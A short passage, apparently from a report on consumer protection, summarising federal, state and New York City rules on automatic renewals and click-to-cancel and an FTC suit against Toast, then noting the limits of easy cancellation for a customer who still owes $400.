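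Some protection remains. A federal law requires online sellers to disclose important terms, get express consent before charging a customer, and provide a simple way to stop recurring charges (Mondaq, *FTC Seeks Comment On Updates To Negative Option Marketing Rule*, 2026). More than 30 states have their own laws on automatic renewal, and New York City passed click-to-cancel rules in July 2026 (Bode, *click to cancel*, 2026). The FTC also still brings individual cases. In autumn 2026 it sued the company Toast over alleged hidden fees and subscription practices (Crowell & Moring, *FTC Blog Updates*, 2026).

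Easier cancellation helps people who forget about a subscription or can't find the button. It would do much less for a customer who signed F, because she could cancel with one click and still owe $400.
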